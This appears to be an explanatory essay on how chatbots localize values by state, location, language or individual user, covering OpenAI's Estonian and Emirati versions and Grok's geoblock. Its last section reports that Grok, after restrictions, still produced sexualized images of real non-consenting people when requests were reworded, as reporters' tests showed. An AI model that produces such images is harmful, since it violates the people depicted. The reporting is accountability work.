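# Units of localization for AI values: state, location, language, culture or individual user

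## What a unit of localization is and how software detects it

Localization is the adaptation of software to people in a particular place or to speakers of a particular language. For most of software's history, this meant translated menus, local currencies and the right date format. For chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which answer open questions, the word has come to cover values as well, such as which subjects the system will discuss, whose law it assumes, and what it calls a disputed territory. A developer who wants a chatbot to behave differently for different people first has to sort them into categories. A *unit of localization* is a category of users for whom the developer sets the values differently, such as the residents of a state, the speakers of a language, or one person. A *localization signal* is a detectable fact that software uses to put a user into that category, such as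 the network address of her phone.

A woman lives in Berlin, has only Turkish citizenship, and speaks Kurdish at home. She asks a chatbot, in Kurdish, whether parents have a right to have their children taught in their own language. Her location groups her with residents of Germany, and the obvious answer concerns Berlin's school law. Her nationality groups her with citizens of Turkey, whose constitution bars schools from teaching them any language but Turkish as a mother tongue. Her language groups her with tens of millions of people, most of them in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, and schools in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq routinely teach in Kurdish. If she has told the chatbot what she cares about and how she likes to discuss it, her personal settings put her in a group of one. All four groupings are accurate, but they lead to different answers, partly about what the law is and partly about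 what a decent law would be.

### How software reads the signals

The most common signal is the IP address, the number a network uses to deliver data to a device. The number contains no place name, so software looks it up in a database that matches blocks of addresses to places. The result is an estimate of where the connection joins the internet, and it is usually more accurate for the country than for the city. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* states that the company uses the IP address to work out a device's general area, both for security and to give more accurate responses. DuckDuckGo, whose Duck.ai service relays questions to other companies' models, guesses the nearest city with the same kind of lookup and passes it on only if the user has turned that option on. According to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, Apple hides the user's IP address from ChatGPT but supplies a general location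 derived from it, for purposes that include preventing fraud and complying with the law. The same rough estimate can therefore be used both to find a restaurant and to decide which country's rules apply, though a mistake matters much more in the second case.

Software can easily get a user's location wrong. A virtual private network, or VPN, relays a user's traffic through another server, and the chatbot receives that server's address. If the woman in Berlin connects through Amsterdam, she counts as a user in the Netherlands. Roaming has a similar, unintended effect because mobile operators commonly carry a travelling customer's data back to the home network before releasing it to the internet. If she visits Istanbul with her German phone contract, she may still appear to be in Germany. A phone that shares its own satellite position locates her far more accurately. ChatGPT users have been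 able to share this position since March 2026, as Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results* (2026) reported, though the function is off by default. But knowing more precisely where she is adds no information about which group she belongs to.

Some signals don't change when the person moves. A SIM card carries a code for the country and operator that issued it. According to ConductAtlas' *Precise GPS Location Optional Collection*, a page from a site that tracks companies' terms of service, the privacy policy of the video generator Kling AI describes inferring location from "your SIM card or IP address". Another such signal is the account country, which the company asks for at sign-up or takes from a phone number, a payment card or an app store. If the woman opened her account in Izmir and never changed the country setting, the account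 is still listed as Turkish after ten years in Berlin.

Software can detect language from the interface or from the prompt. A phone or browser reports a *locale*, a short tag that joins a language to a region, such as German as used in Germany. According to CodeGym's *Where to get the locale*, a lesson for programmers who build apps inside ChatGPT, ChatGPT attaches the user's locale to every request an app receives. The tag records a choice from a menu, so on a device without Kurdish menus the woman will have chosen Turkish or German. The prompt needs no separate detector, because the model already has the text and may answer as people writing in that language tend to. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, found that chatbots draw on prompt language when a question names no country. They object that immigrants, foreign students and diaspora communities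 often write in whatever language is most comfortable, which may not be the language of the state whose rules they live under.

Finally, the user can supply the signal, either by filling in a settings page or by mentioning something in passing that the system remembers. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT search* gives the example of a user who once said that she was vegan and lived in San Francisco. When she later asks for nearby restaurants, ChatGPT may search for vegan ones in that city. Memory can also hold information that no passport or SIM card records, such as that someone thinks of herself as a Kurd first and a Berliner second. But it can also lead the system to categorize someone based on a single remark. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists essentialism and profiling among the risks of fitting a language model to individuals.

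Software often receives several of these signals at once, and for the woman in Berlin they conflict. Someone at the company therefore has to decide whether the account overrides the IP address, or the prompt overrides both. This seemingly technical choice determines which of her group memberships will count.

### Where the adaptation takes effect

A signal only sorts people into groups, so some part of the system has to make it behave differently for each group. Developers can use several parts for this, which differ in how easily they can target one group and how much an outsider can see.

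The earliest is the training data, the text from which a model learns. Kirk and colleagues count a chatbot trained on Chinese internet data as already customised to a national context, since it is likely to suit Chinese users' norms and values as well as their language. This happens without software detecting anything. Every user gets a model that reflects the habits of the people who wrote the corpus. If the model was trained on many languages, the language of the prompt probably affects which writers' habits it reflects, even though nobody planned this.

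Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* reported that OpenAI was using such methods, under the name post-training, for a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates. Fine-tuning produces a separate version of the model, so the developer also needs a rule that uses the signals to determine who receives it.

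A system prompt is a cheaper way to localize a model's answers. The company places this text ahead of the conversation, normally out of the user's sight, and can write a new one for each request, for example to tell the model that the user is in Germany and that it should answer accordingly. Researchers who query a model from outside generally cannot read the system prompt. Wang and Suresh warn that commercial services may apply hidden localization, routing or safety instructions, so they present their results as findings about deployed services rather than about the models alone.

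The last place is an output filter, a separate program that checks the finished answer and removes or replaces parts of it. A related but cruder method, *geoblocking*, switches a function off entirely for users in a given location. Filtering is the easiest form of adaptation to disclose because the filter removes something specific. In *Our approach to localization*, OpenAI promises to mark legally required omissions in each response, stating the type of information removed and the reason. It also says that localization may change language or tone but not the substance or balance of facts. How far anyone can check these promises depends on where the adaptation happens. If a model never learned a fact, or learned to talk around it, there is no deleted passage to mark.

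Kirk and colleagues reserve *personalisation* for fitting a model to one user's own feedback, and *customisation* for fitting it to a field or a context. They propose limiting personalisation in three tiers. States or supranational bodies set fixed restrictions, the provider may add restrictions or requirements, and the individual sets their own requirements within what the first two tiers allow. This division is sensible, but the top tier works only once it is clear which state's restrictions apply, and that is unclear for a woman who lives under one state, votes in another and speaks the language of neither majority.

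### A people in the political sense

Talk of a country's or community's values usually implies a claim about a *people*, which political theorists also call by the Greek word *demos*, meaning a group whose members are entitled to make binding decisions together. Collective self-government is making those decisions through procedures in which the members have a say. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2011), in *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU*, define a demos as a political community that shares a purpose and has the institutions it needs to govern itself, such as parties, elections and a public debate that all members can follow.

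None of the categories in the Berlin example meets that description automatically. The residents of a state include people with no part in governing it. Millions of foreigners in Germany, including the woman in the example, obey its laws and pay its taxes but cannot vote in federal elections. A language community may be far larger than any people, as with English speakers, who do not make laws together. Or one people may speak several languages, as in Switzerland, where citizens with four national languages govern themselves in common. A culture is vaguer still. It consists of shared practices and expectations, and its members have no procedure for adopting or amending a position, so a claim about what a culture holds is an observation, perhaps a good one, rather than a report of a decision.

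Whether the Kurds are a people in this sense is a hard case. Residents of the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, Kurds and others, elect its parliament and government, but the woman in Berlin does not. Kurdish speakers as a whole have no common institutions, so they would not qualify under the definition just given. That conclusion seems too quick, since a group would lose its claim to self-government because several states have kept it from governing itself. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig wrote their definition to show that the European Union has no single demos, not to cover stateless nations. *The Idea of European Demoicracy* (Nicolaïdis, 2013) allows a looser test. It suggests that it may be enough for citizens to see their main democratic involvement as centred on their own institutions, but one state may acknowledge several peoples, some of those peoples may not be national, and some individuals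 identify with more than one people or with none.

### The boundary problem

The members of a group cannot decide who its members are, at least not to begin with. Frederick Whelan called this the boundary problem in a 1983 paper, and he thought democratic theory could not solve it. Democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it presupposes the group. Whelan called the question of who belongs a "logically prior matter" (quoted in Song 2012, *The boundary problem in democratic theory*). Robert Goodin wrote in a 2007 article, "Until we have an electorate we cannot have an election" (quoted in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, 2017). A preliminary vote on the electorate would not solve the problem, because a second body would have to determine the membership of the first, and then something would have to determine the membership of the second (Miller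 2020, *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*).

*The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) illustrates the point with Northern Ireland. A referendum there, or across the United Kingdom, could give democratic support to the existing border. An Irish nationalist and his unionist opponent may both be sincere democrats, but the nationalist would not be persuaded by the result because he disputes that border. He would see the choice of electorate as a kind of gerrymandering.

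The same thing would happen to a company that let Kurds vote on how its chatbot should discuss schooling in Kurdish. The company would need a list of eligible voters. If it used accounts that write in Kurdish, it would leave out the many Kurds who write in Turkish. If it used connections from towns in south-eastern Turkey, it would leave out Kurds in Berlin and include local Arabs and Turks. The choice of signal would determine who could vote. Ordinary localization also uses a signal to select a group, but doesn't give that group a vote.

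Theorists who think the problem has a solution have mostly offered one of two principles. Under the *all-affected* principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. Arrhenius defends it with a thought experiment in which the United States government holds a referendum on whether to test a nuclear weapon over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. American voters choose the border. Something has plainly gone wrong, yet the vote was proper if existing state boundaries fix the electorate. Whelan had objected that the principle would require a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that this counts against the principle as a working procedure, but not as an ideal for judging the procedures that people can actually run.

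Miller's objection is more fundamental because it concerns the ideal itself. Job candidates have a great deal at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand fair consideration of their interests, but being affected does not in general give them a right to vote. On the whole, Miller prefers the *all-subjected* principle, under which people bound by a body's decisions should belong to that body. Laws shape the whole course of a life and the state enforces them, so people who live under them risk domination, and a voice in making them offers some protection. Goodin objects that states now criminalise terrorism or drug trafficking wherever in the world it occurs, so nearly everyone is formally subject to nearly every state's laws. Miller replies that a law which merely might apply to someone one day does not shape her life in the way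 that gives her a claim to a say in making it. His reply is persuasive for most people in most places, though it relies heavily on a difference of degree.

The two principles give different results for the woman in Berlin. Being subject to German law gives her a strong claim to a German vote, which she lacks, and makes her existing Turkish vote harder to justify. Being affected gives her some claim to vote in both countries, but it gives many other people a claim too. *Proximity principle adieu* observes that people tend to drop a principle of inclusion once they see how far it would extend the vote.

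Which principle suits a chatbot depends on where its rules come from. If a state orders a company to filter certain answers, the order is law, and the all-subjected principle applies in the usual way. A company's own default (what the model does unless the user asks for something else) binds nobody, since a user who dislikes it can change the setting or leave. Miller describes a similar case, in which a residents' association plans to plant trees and repaint buildings. The association coerces no one, yet someone who lives there should surely have a say, and Miller has to return to the all-affected principle to explain why. Defaults that reach hundreds of millions of people look more like the association's plans than like a statute, which suggests that those people have a claim to be heard but not to decide.

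Miller suggests, more generally, that we stop treating the problem as one about voters alone. He distinguishes the *domain* of a decision (where and to whom it applies), the *constituency* (who takes part in making it) and the *scope* (which issues are up for decision). Ideally these line up, so that the people who decide are the same people the decision applies to, and the matters they decide are properly theirs. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) holds that in an ideal world the constituency could be unlimited but the scope could not. In these terms a unit of localization is a domain, because the developer has specified to whom certain values will apply. Often there is no constituency.

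Song argues that the territorial state should set the boundaries of the demos, because it secures equal rights, is the main site of the solidarity that democracy needs, and ties representatives to identifiable constituents. An electorate that changed with each decision would be too unstable to do these things, and a global one would be too large. If she is right, location is the best-justified signal, provided the state gives its residents a vote. Miller appeals to the same values of equality and solidarity but accepts that they will sometimes favour redrawing a boundary. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* calls the boundary problem an analytical distraction from reforming the international order, and argues that some exclusions are plainly wrong and can be condemned without a theory of the demos.

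The idea of *demoicracy*, from the plural *demoi*, helps where more than one people has a stake. It is a political order of several peoples "who govern together but not as one", as Nicolaïdis writes of the European Union. Its supporters reject both the view that democracy must stay inside separate nation-states and the view that Europe should become one state with one people. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig turn the idea into seven principles. Under the first, each people controls whether it joins or leaves and whether the basic rules change; others forbid discrimination between member peoples and give citizens and peoples equal legislative rights. They concede that their method, which is based on what representatives would agree to under fair conditions, does not settle who the peoples are. Palomo Hernández (2024) denies that demoicracy is a real alternative to the older theories of European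 integration, and Nicolaïdis herself is agnostic about its validity outside Europe. Its more modest contribution to the study of localization is the idea that peoples can share a set of rules without becoming a single people, provided that each of them has agreed to share them.

### Three questions to put to each case

A unit is *over-inclusive* when it includes people outside the group it stands for. For example, "users in Germany" correctly includes tourists, and it becomes over-inclusive only when someone presents the values attached to it as those of the German people.

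A unit is *under-inclusive* when it misses people who belong. Song reports that citizenship is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive if either of the two principles is correct, because it counts expatriates whom the state's policies may barely affect and leaves out long-term foreign residents who live under those policies. The woman in Berlin is an example of over-inclusion as a Turkish citizen and of under-inclusion as a German resident.

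A unit might include exactly the members of a people and still leave open who authorised the values attached to it, because a company could have written them on its own. Showing that the values are good doesn't settle this either. *Who should decide?* separates who should make a decision from how to make it and what the right answer is, and a chatbot's wise reply about schooling in Kurdish would be evidence only about the right answer. In the Berlin case, the German parliament can authorise rules for chatbots in Germany, but the woman had no vote in electing it. She can vote for the Turkish parliament, but it has no ordinary power over what a company shows her in Berlin. No body exists that could authorise values for Kurdish speakers as a whole.

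## OpenAI's localized ChatGPT for Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

A state has a body that can adopt rules for everyone on its territory, which Kurdish speakers as a whole lack. Through its OpenAI for Countries programme, OpenAI negotiates with governments over data centres, software for schools and adapted versions of its models. Eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, each with a differently structured deal, according to Reuters' *With 'OpenAI for Countries', ChatGPT maker seeks to increase global AI use* (2026). Estonia was putting ChatGPT Edu, an edition for educational institutions, into secondary schools across the country. In the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies, OpenAI was working with other companies to build data centres and would be their first customer.

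Two texts published on 6 February 2026 concerned ChatGPT's answers. In the post *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), subtitled "Our approach to localization", OpenAI set limits on what a local version may change. Albergotti (2026) wrote in the Semafor news report *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was preparing a ChatGPT for the Emirates that would suit the country's dialect, political outlook and speech restrictions.

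### What localization may change

OpenAI presents localization as something governments asked for. Most countries can't train a leading model themselves, so they want "sovereign AI they can build with us". OpenAI describes a locally relevant system as one that speaks with local accents, respects local laws and reflects "cultural norms and values". The post's only example is a pilot version of ChatGPT Edu in Estonia, which incorporates the country's curricula and approaches to teaching.

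Reflecting a country's values is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's limit on changing the substance or balance of facts, because it seems unlikely that a chatbot could do so through tone alone. Suppose a nineteen-year-old asks whether she can refuse a marriage her parents have arranged. The chatbot can speak of her parents more or less respectfully without altering a fact. But if it opens with a daughter's duties in one country and with her legal right to refuse in another, it has changed more than the tone, even if both answers contain the same sentences. OpenAI's wording refers to the balance of *facts*, so it may still allow a local version to weigh moral considerations differently.

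Local law can also change an answer. OpenAI promises to mark omissions required by law, without revealing the removed content, and to identify any information it adds. A marked omission is much better than a silent one, but it still affects the answer's balance. If a statute bans favourable statements about some group and permits hostile ones, the remaining text will be hostile. The reader will know what type of information is missing but won't be able to read it.

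The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public document on how its models should behave, states that localization "(except as it relates to legal compliance)" should never override any principle above the level of a guideline. Guidelines are the weakest rules in the document, and context alone can be enough for a model to set one aside. Objectivity ranks higher, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. A local version of ChatGPT may therefore be more formal or more chatty, but it should not lean towards a government's view unless the law requires it.

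The February post says that localization will not override the binding rules, without mentioning the exception, and covers legally required omissions in a separate promise. The two texts are compatible if that promise describes how OpenAI will apply the exception, by following the law and telling the user that it has done so. But the exception in the Spec covers more than omissions. It would also cover a law that required a particular name for a disputed island, or a paragraph of official history in every answer about the founding of the state.

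How safe it is to make an exception for local law depends on how a country makes its laws. If an Estonian minister asked for friendlier coverage of the governing party, OpenAI should refuse under its own rules. To turn the request into a statute, the minister would need a majority in parliament, and the Supreme Court could still strike the statute down. In the United Arab Emirates, the government can legislate by decree. A 2021 decree-law on cybercrime already punishes people who publish false news online, or material that harms the reputation of the state. Because the rule is vague, OpenAI would have to guess what counts as harm, and a cautious lawyer would interpret it broadly.

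Later revisions of the Spec seem to have left all this in place. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to localization in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026, which dealt largely with teenagers. OpenAI published a larger revision on 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the red-line principles, which contain the localization clause, were unchanged, but that the new text put more emphasis on violations of applicable law as a reason for the rules that nobody can override.

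In the October revision, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style because the right manner of answering varies with language, culture and the individual, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Users and developers may ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not choose one by guessing what they want to hear. By that standard, it should not treat a connection from Abu Dhabi as a request for the Emirati government's point of view.

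### Which promises cover which version

Albergotti describes two products for the Emirates. OpenAI officials told him that one, a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT, was for the country's government, would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. A single unnamed source who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's, but the parties were still working out the details at the time. Retraining the model would cost too much, but post-training can, for example, make better use of the dialect samples already in the training data.

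The public would keep the global ChatGPT, which would work much as it does elsewhere except where Emirati law prohibits certain content. Users would then see a notice about the restriction. Albergotti imagines a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, where someone who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violates local law.

The February post says that OpenAI's rules "apply everywhere our models are deployed", but some of the commitments in the post and in the Model Spec are narrower. The red lines that cover every deployment bar anyone from using the models for persecution, mass surveillance, manipulation or "eroding participation in civic processes", and OpenAI also commits to protecting users' privacy. The limits on localization and the promise of transparency apply only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. OpenAI encourages, but does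 not require, developers who build on its models and administrators of an organisation's ChatGPT subscription to follow these commitments too.

| Version | Red lines for every deployment | Limits on localization and promise of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Global ChatGPT in the Emirates | Binding | Binding, with the exception for legal compliance |
| Fine-tuned version for the Emirati government | Binding | Probably optional, if the government or a partner runs it |
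| ChatGPT Edu in Estonian schools | Binding | Probably optional, since an organisation administers it |
| Ordinary ChatGPT on an Estonian pupil's own account | Binding | Binding, with the exception for legal compliance |

If this reading is right, the reported political line would break none of the rules on localization. The Spec lets a developer's explicit instruction override the default of objectivity. OpenAI has pledged never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity, but it says the pledge applies only to first-party products such as ChatGPT. The pledge also covers only system messages, while Albergotti describes post-training.

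The red line against manipulation would still apply, but how much it forbids depends on who uses the chatbot. A ministry that wants its own staff to draft letters in line with government policy is acting like any other employer. A public service that used the same model to teach residents that criticism of the rulers is illegitimate would be manipulating them, at least in the ordinary sense of the word. The ban on eroding civic participation offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies only where residents already have some role in civic life.

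The Estonian row of the table is more surprising. Estonian pupils appear to have no firmer promise that the facts they get will be balanced than Emirati officials have, even though Estonia is the democracy of the two and a school assistant that follows the national curriculum sounds harmless. OpenAI might apply the stricter rules to the pilot anyway, but the Spec doesn't require an administrator to accept them.

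According to the Spec, users of an organisation's version "can always access a transparent experience" through the consumer products. An Estonian pupil can open ChatGPT at home and compare the answers. An official in Abu Dhabi can do the same, though some content may have been removed from the consumer version there because of Emirati law. Both can do this only as long as their governments leave the consumer product available.

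### What Abu Dhabi signed in November

By November 2026 the relationship involved much more than a chatbot. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reports a set of agreements that followed a meeting between Abu Dhabi's crown prince and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In one project, the government and OpenAI will translate selected policies and regulations into a form that software can apply, so that AI systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. So far this project consists of a single pilot, on food imports, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. A separate five-year agreement will bring Frontier, an OpenAI platform for organisations, to government, business and education. Neither article mentions the fine-tuned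 ChatGPT.

That pilot is a more accountable kind of localization than localizing a political outlook, because each assessment refers to the regulation behind it and an official makes the final decision. An importer whose shipment fails the check may have had no part in making the regulation, but could in principle ask which written rule the shipment broke and who issued it. Someone who reads a slightly flattering account of the monarchy has no comparable rule to ask about.

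Abu Dhabi is also only one of the seven emirates, and a country-level unit hides differences among them. Sharjah bans the sale of alcohol while neighbouring Dubai licenses it, so the correct legal answer to "Can I buy wine here?" depends on the emirate. A chatbot that relied on an IP address to locate the user could easily give the wrong answer.

The Abu Dhabi systems will run on computers inside the Emirates, which is another meaning of "local". OpenAI's customers can ask for *inference residency*, which keeps the computation of answers in a particular country. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, says that one October model does not support residency in the Emirates, and that this restriction depends on where the computation runs, not on where the user is. A model can answer exactly the same way in Abu Dhabi as in Ohio, and it can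 follow Emirati law from either place. The phrase "sovereign AI" blurs where a model runs with how it answers, although control over the machines gives nobody a mandate to choose the model's values.

### Residents, citizens and speakers

About eleven million people live in the Emirates. The last official estimate counted roughly 950,000 citizens in 2010, and most estimates since then put citizens at little more than a tenth of the population. The rest are foreigners, many from South Asia, and few will ever become citizens, however long they stay. "Users in the Emirates" is an accurate category for applying Emirati law, which binds foreign residents as well as citizens. But if OpenAI or the government presented the tuned chatbot's outlook as the values of the people who live there, the claim would wrongly include about nine residents in ten. The chatbot's dialect would also suit only a minority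 of residents. The category also leaves out the small number of Emiratis who study or work abroad.

If the unit were narrowed to citizens, it would still be unclear what those citizens had authorised. The rulers of the seven emirates choose the president from among themselves. The Federal National Council, the nearest thing to a parliament, has forty members and a mainly advisory role. The rulers appoint half of the members and choose which citizens can vote for the other half. In 2023, just under 400,000 citizens were eligible to vote.

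Estonia has just under 1.4 million people, and in the 2021 census close to three in ten gave Russian as their mother tongue. Many of these Russian speakers are Estonian citizens with full voting rights. Others are Russian citizens, and some are stateless, mostly people who did not acquire another citizenship after the Soviet Union collapsed, and their descendants. Russian citizens and stateless residents together make up about a tenth of the population. They cannot vote in parliamentary elections, and a 2025 constitutional amendment also ended their right to vote in local elections, although stateless residents could still vote in the local elections that October.

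The pilot uses a smaller unit, secondary school pupils. Hardly any of them could have voted for the parliament in office, because the voting age for national elections is eighteen. This is only a weak objection to the state deciding for them, since every state sets a curriculum for children who had no vote on it, and their parents and older siblings can vote the government out. But the parents of a stateless pupil may have no vote either, and then the usual justification for deciding on the child's behalf is missing.

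OpenAI's policy lets localization change language freely, but the language of schooling is one of the most contested public questions in Estonia. The country began moving its Russian-language schools to teaching in Estonian in 2024 and intends to finish by 2030. If a pupil in the mainly Russian-speaking city of Narva asks the school's assistant in Russian to explain photosynthesis, a Russian answer helps her with biology, while an Estonian answer serves the policy that parliament adopted. A developer could choose either language and fully comply with OpenAI's rule on substance and balance. The Kurdish speaker in Berlin raised the same issue, which the rule would treat as a matter of presentation.

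History poses a different problem because Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, which the Russian government denies and some Russian-speaking families dispute. The evidence supports the curriculum, and a vote in parliament would not change that. OpenAI's limit is right for questions of fact like this one, since neither the ministry nor the minority should be able to alter the answer. The state can properly decide how much time the subject gets, which documents pupils read and at what age, and "local curricula" accurately describes these choices.

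### What a government's signature proves

A government's signature on an agreement with OpenAI shows that the people in charge accept its terms and can commit the state's money and staff. Foreign governments and companies generally require little more than this, because they deal with whoever effectively controls a territory. The philosopher Thomas Pogge criticized the results in trade and finance in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). A ruler who seizes power can sell the country's oil and borrow in its name, leaving the population with the debt and without the oil. A company that let any government define its people's values would grant a similar privilege. A chatbot that keeps attributing a ruler's opinions to his people could make it harder for them to express different ones, even though values don't run out as oil does.

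Defenders of governments as spokesmen can reasonably ask who else should speak. If OpenAI went around the Emirati government and consulted activists, clerics or a panel of its own choosing, it would be deciding who represents Emiratis. An American company that certified some governments as legitimate and ignored others would hold a power that nobody gave it. John Rawls argued in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal societies should accept certain non-democratic ones as equals, provided they respect basic human rights, consult their members and have officials who give dissenters a serious answer. Emirati rulers have traditions of consultation, and the Edelman Trust Barometer, an annual international survey, regularly finds very high trust in government there.

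This reply justifies dealing with the Emirati government, but it doesn't show that citizens consent to what their government wants. Rawls's own standard requires room for dissent, and the cybercrime law leaves little. Survey answers are also weaker evidence in a country where criticism can lead to prosecution. Even sincere trust isn't authorisation, because someone may think her government competent and still not want its opinions in every answer about politics.

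Albergotti reports that OpenAI is developing the tuned Emirati version with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser, and he leads the country's largest sovereign wealth fund. MGX, an investment firm that G42 backs, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and Altman was seeking a further $50 billion when the report appeared. OpenAI would therefore be judging requests from people whose capital it may want, under rules that it wrote and can rewrite, though none of this shows that money bought a political line.

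Estonia's signature is better evidence of public support than the UAE's, since voters chose the parliament behind the government and can replace it, but it is still weak evidence of what people think about a chatbot. Few Estonians probably voted with ChatGPT Edu in mind, and an election settles hundreds of questions at once. The vote is best read as authorising a government to run schools, and the government then chose this tool as it might choose a textbook. That is enough authority for a school pilot, but not for a national version of ChatGPT that claimed to give the Estonian view of marriage or immigration.

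OpenAI also consults people without going through governments. *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people around the world about how OpenAI's models should behave, and OpenAI changed the Spec in places where they disagreed with it. Such a survey can show OpenAI what it has overlooked, but it cannot represent a small state. In a sample of a thousand drawn in proportion to world population, the expected number of Estonians is well below one. The respondents also had no decision-making power. Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final text, so the minimum rules for every national version have no popular mandate of their own.

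### The case for the state as the unit

Still, the state has practical advantages over every other unit in the Berlin example. It publishes its laws, so a user can look up what a notice refers to. It has courts, and it can fine companies or order them to change their products. An Estonian parent who thinks the school assistant treats Russian-speaking pupils unfairly can complain to the school, the ministry or the Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws and public bodies respect the constitution. She can sue if none of them helps.

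Over-inclusion also has some advantages. To tailor a chatbot more closely to the Emirati people, OpenAI would have to know each user's nationality, and two colleagues might get different answers to the same political question because they hold different passports. With one set of rules for everyone in the territory, OpenAI does not have to ask users their nationality or, in Estonia, guess from a surname whether a pupil belongs to the Russian minority.

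These advantages come mostly from the state's role as lawmaker, and they shrink as localization moves from law to political outlook. The Emirates also have courts and ministries, but a resident who publicly complained that the official chatbot flatters the rulers might break the same law that shaped it. The legal notice in the global ChatGPT is the more honest of the two reported designs because it attributes the restriction to Emirati law, which does apply to everyone there, and makes no claim about what Emiratis believe. A fine-tuned political outlook would come with no such attribution unless someone added it.

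States may also find it harder to impose an outlook than a legal restriction. Albergotti expects governments to have more trouble controlling AI models than they had with social media, because users can trick a model into ignoring its restrictions or run an open model on a phone. These workarounds help people who know they are getting a filtered answer and want another, but pupils and officials who use the assistant their institution provides have less reason to seek one.

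## Rules that follow location and rules that follow the account in Grok and WeChat

People would see OpenAI's reported notice about Emirati law only while they are in the Emirates. A company can also attach a rule to a user's account, so that it still applies after she moves abroad. X, Elon Musk's social network, chose location in January 2026 when it restricted the images its chatbot Grok would make. Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, chose the account, and censors people according to the phone number they signed up with.

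### Grok's geoblock

In late December 2025, X began letting users edit any picture on the platform with Grok, and many users had it undress women and sometimes children in photos. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update from the Paris nonprofit AI Forensics, reports that around half of 20,000 sampled Grok images from that period showed people in minimal attire. By 11 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether.

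Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, quotes a 14 January announcement by X's safety team. X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for every user. It also said it would block users from generating such images, through the Grok account and in the version of Grok built into X, "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The Record, a news site, found this confusing, because the geoblock seems to ban in some countries what X had just banned everywhere. Perhaps X meant that the worldwide ban covered requests to the public Grok account, while Grok would refuse people who used it privately inside X only where the law required it.

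Musk described a similar arrangement for pictures of invented people. The Shortcut's *Grok will no longer make people wear bikinis when prompted* quotes him as saying that Grok's adult setting should allow upper-body nudity of imaginary adults, as in R-rated films, and that this "will vary in other regions" with local law. The default therefore follows an American film rating, and another country gets a different default only if it has passed a law.

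X did not name the jurisdictions in its announcement. Thubron's *X blocks Grok from generating revealing images of real people* reports that the United Kingdom was one of them, and that people who tried there saw the message "Unfortunately I can't generate that kind of image." The message doesn't mention a law, so a British user can't tell whether the refusal comes from British law or X's own policy. OpenAI, by contrast, has promised to give the reason when it leaves something out.

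Testers soon found gaps in the restrictions. AI Forensics found that the share of minimally dressed people in Grok's images on X had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. This was no later than the day of the announcement, so X had probably changed something earlier, and the geoblock can't explain much of the fall. Grok's own website and app, which the announcement did not cover, still produced full nudity and sexual acts. Thubron cites The Verge's finding that people in the UK could still undress real women in images on X, often just by rewording the request.

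Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain then gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another wearing clothes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. They got sexualized images from 45 of 55 prompts in mid-January and from 29 of 43 late in the month. In many of the prompts, they warned that the person had not consented. The reporters did not ask for full nudity, and the published figures don't separate the two countries, so the test can't isolate the effect of the geoblock. But a reporter in London got pictures of a colleague after telling Grok that the man would hate the pictures. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

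Regulators have moved slowly. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, welcomed X's announcement but continued the investigation it had opened two days earlier. It could not investigate image creation in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. In October Ofcom reported that Grok's developer, formerly xAI and now SpaceXAI, had restricted that service as well, and that people with UK IP addresses could no longer make, view or share pornographic images there. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case against X as still open that month, with no provisional finding. Vergnolle (2026) notes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December, and that none of X's three annual reports on its platform's risks, which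 EU law requires, had assessed Grok.

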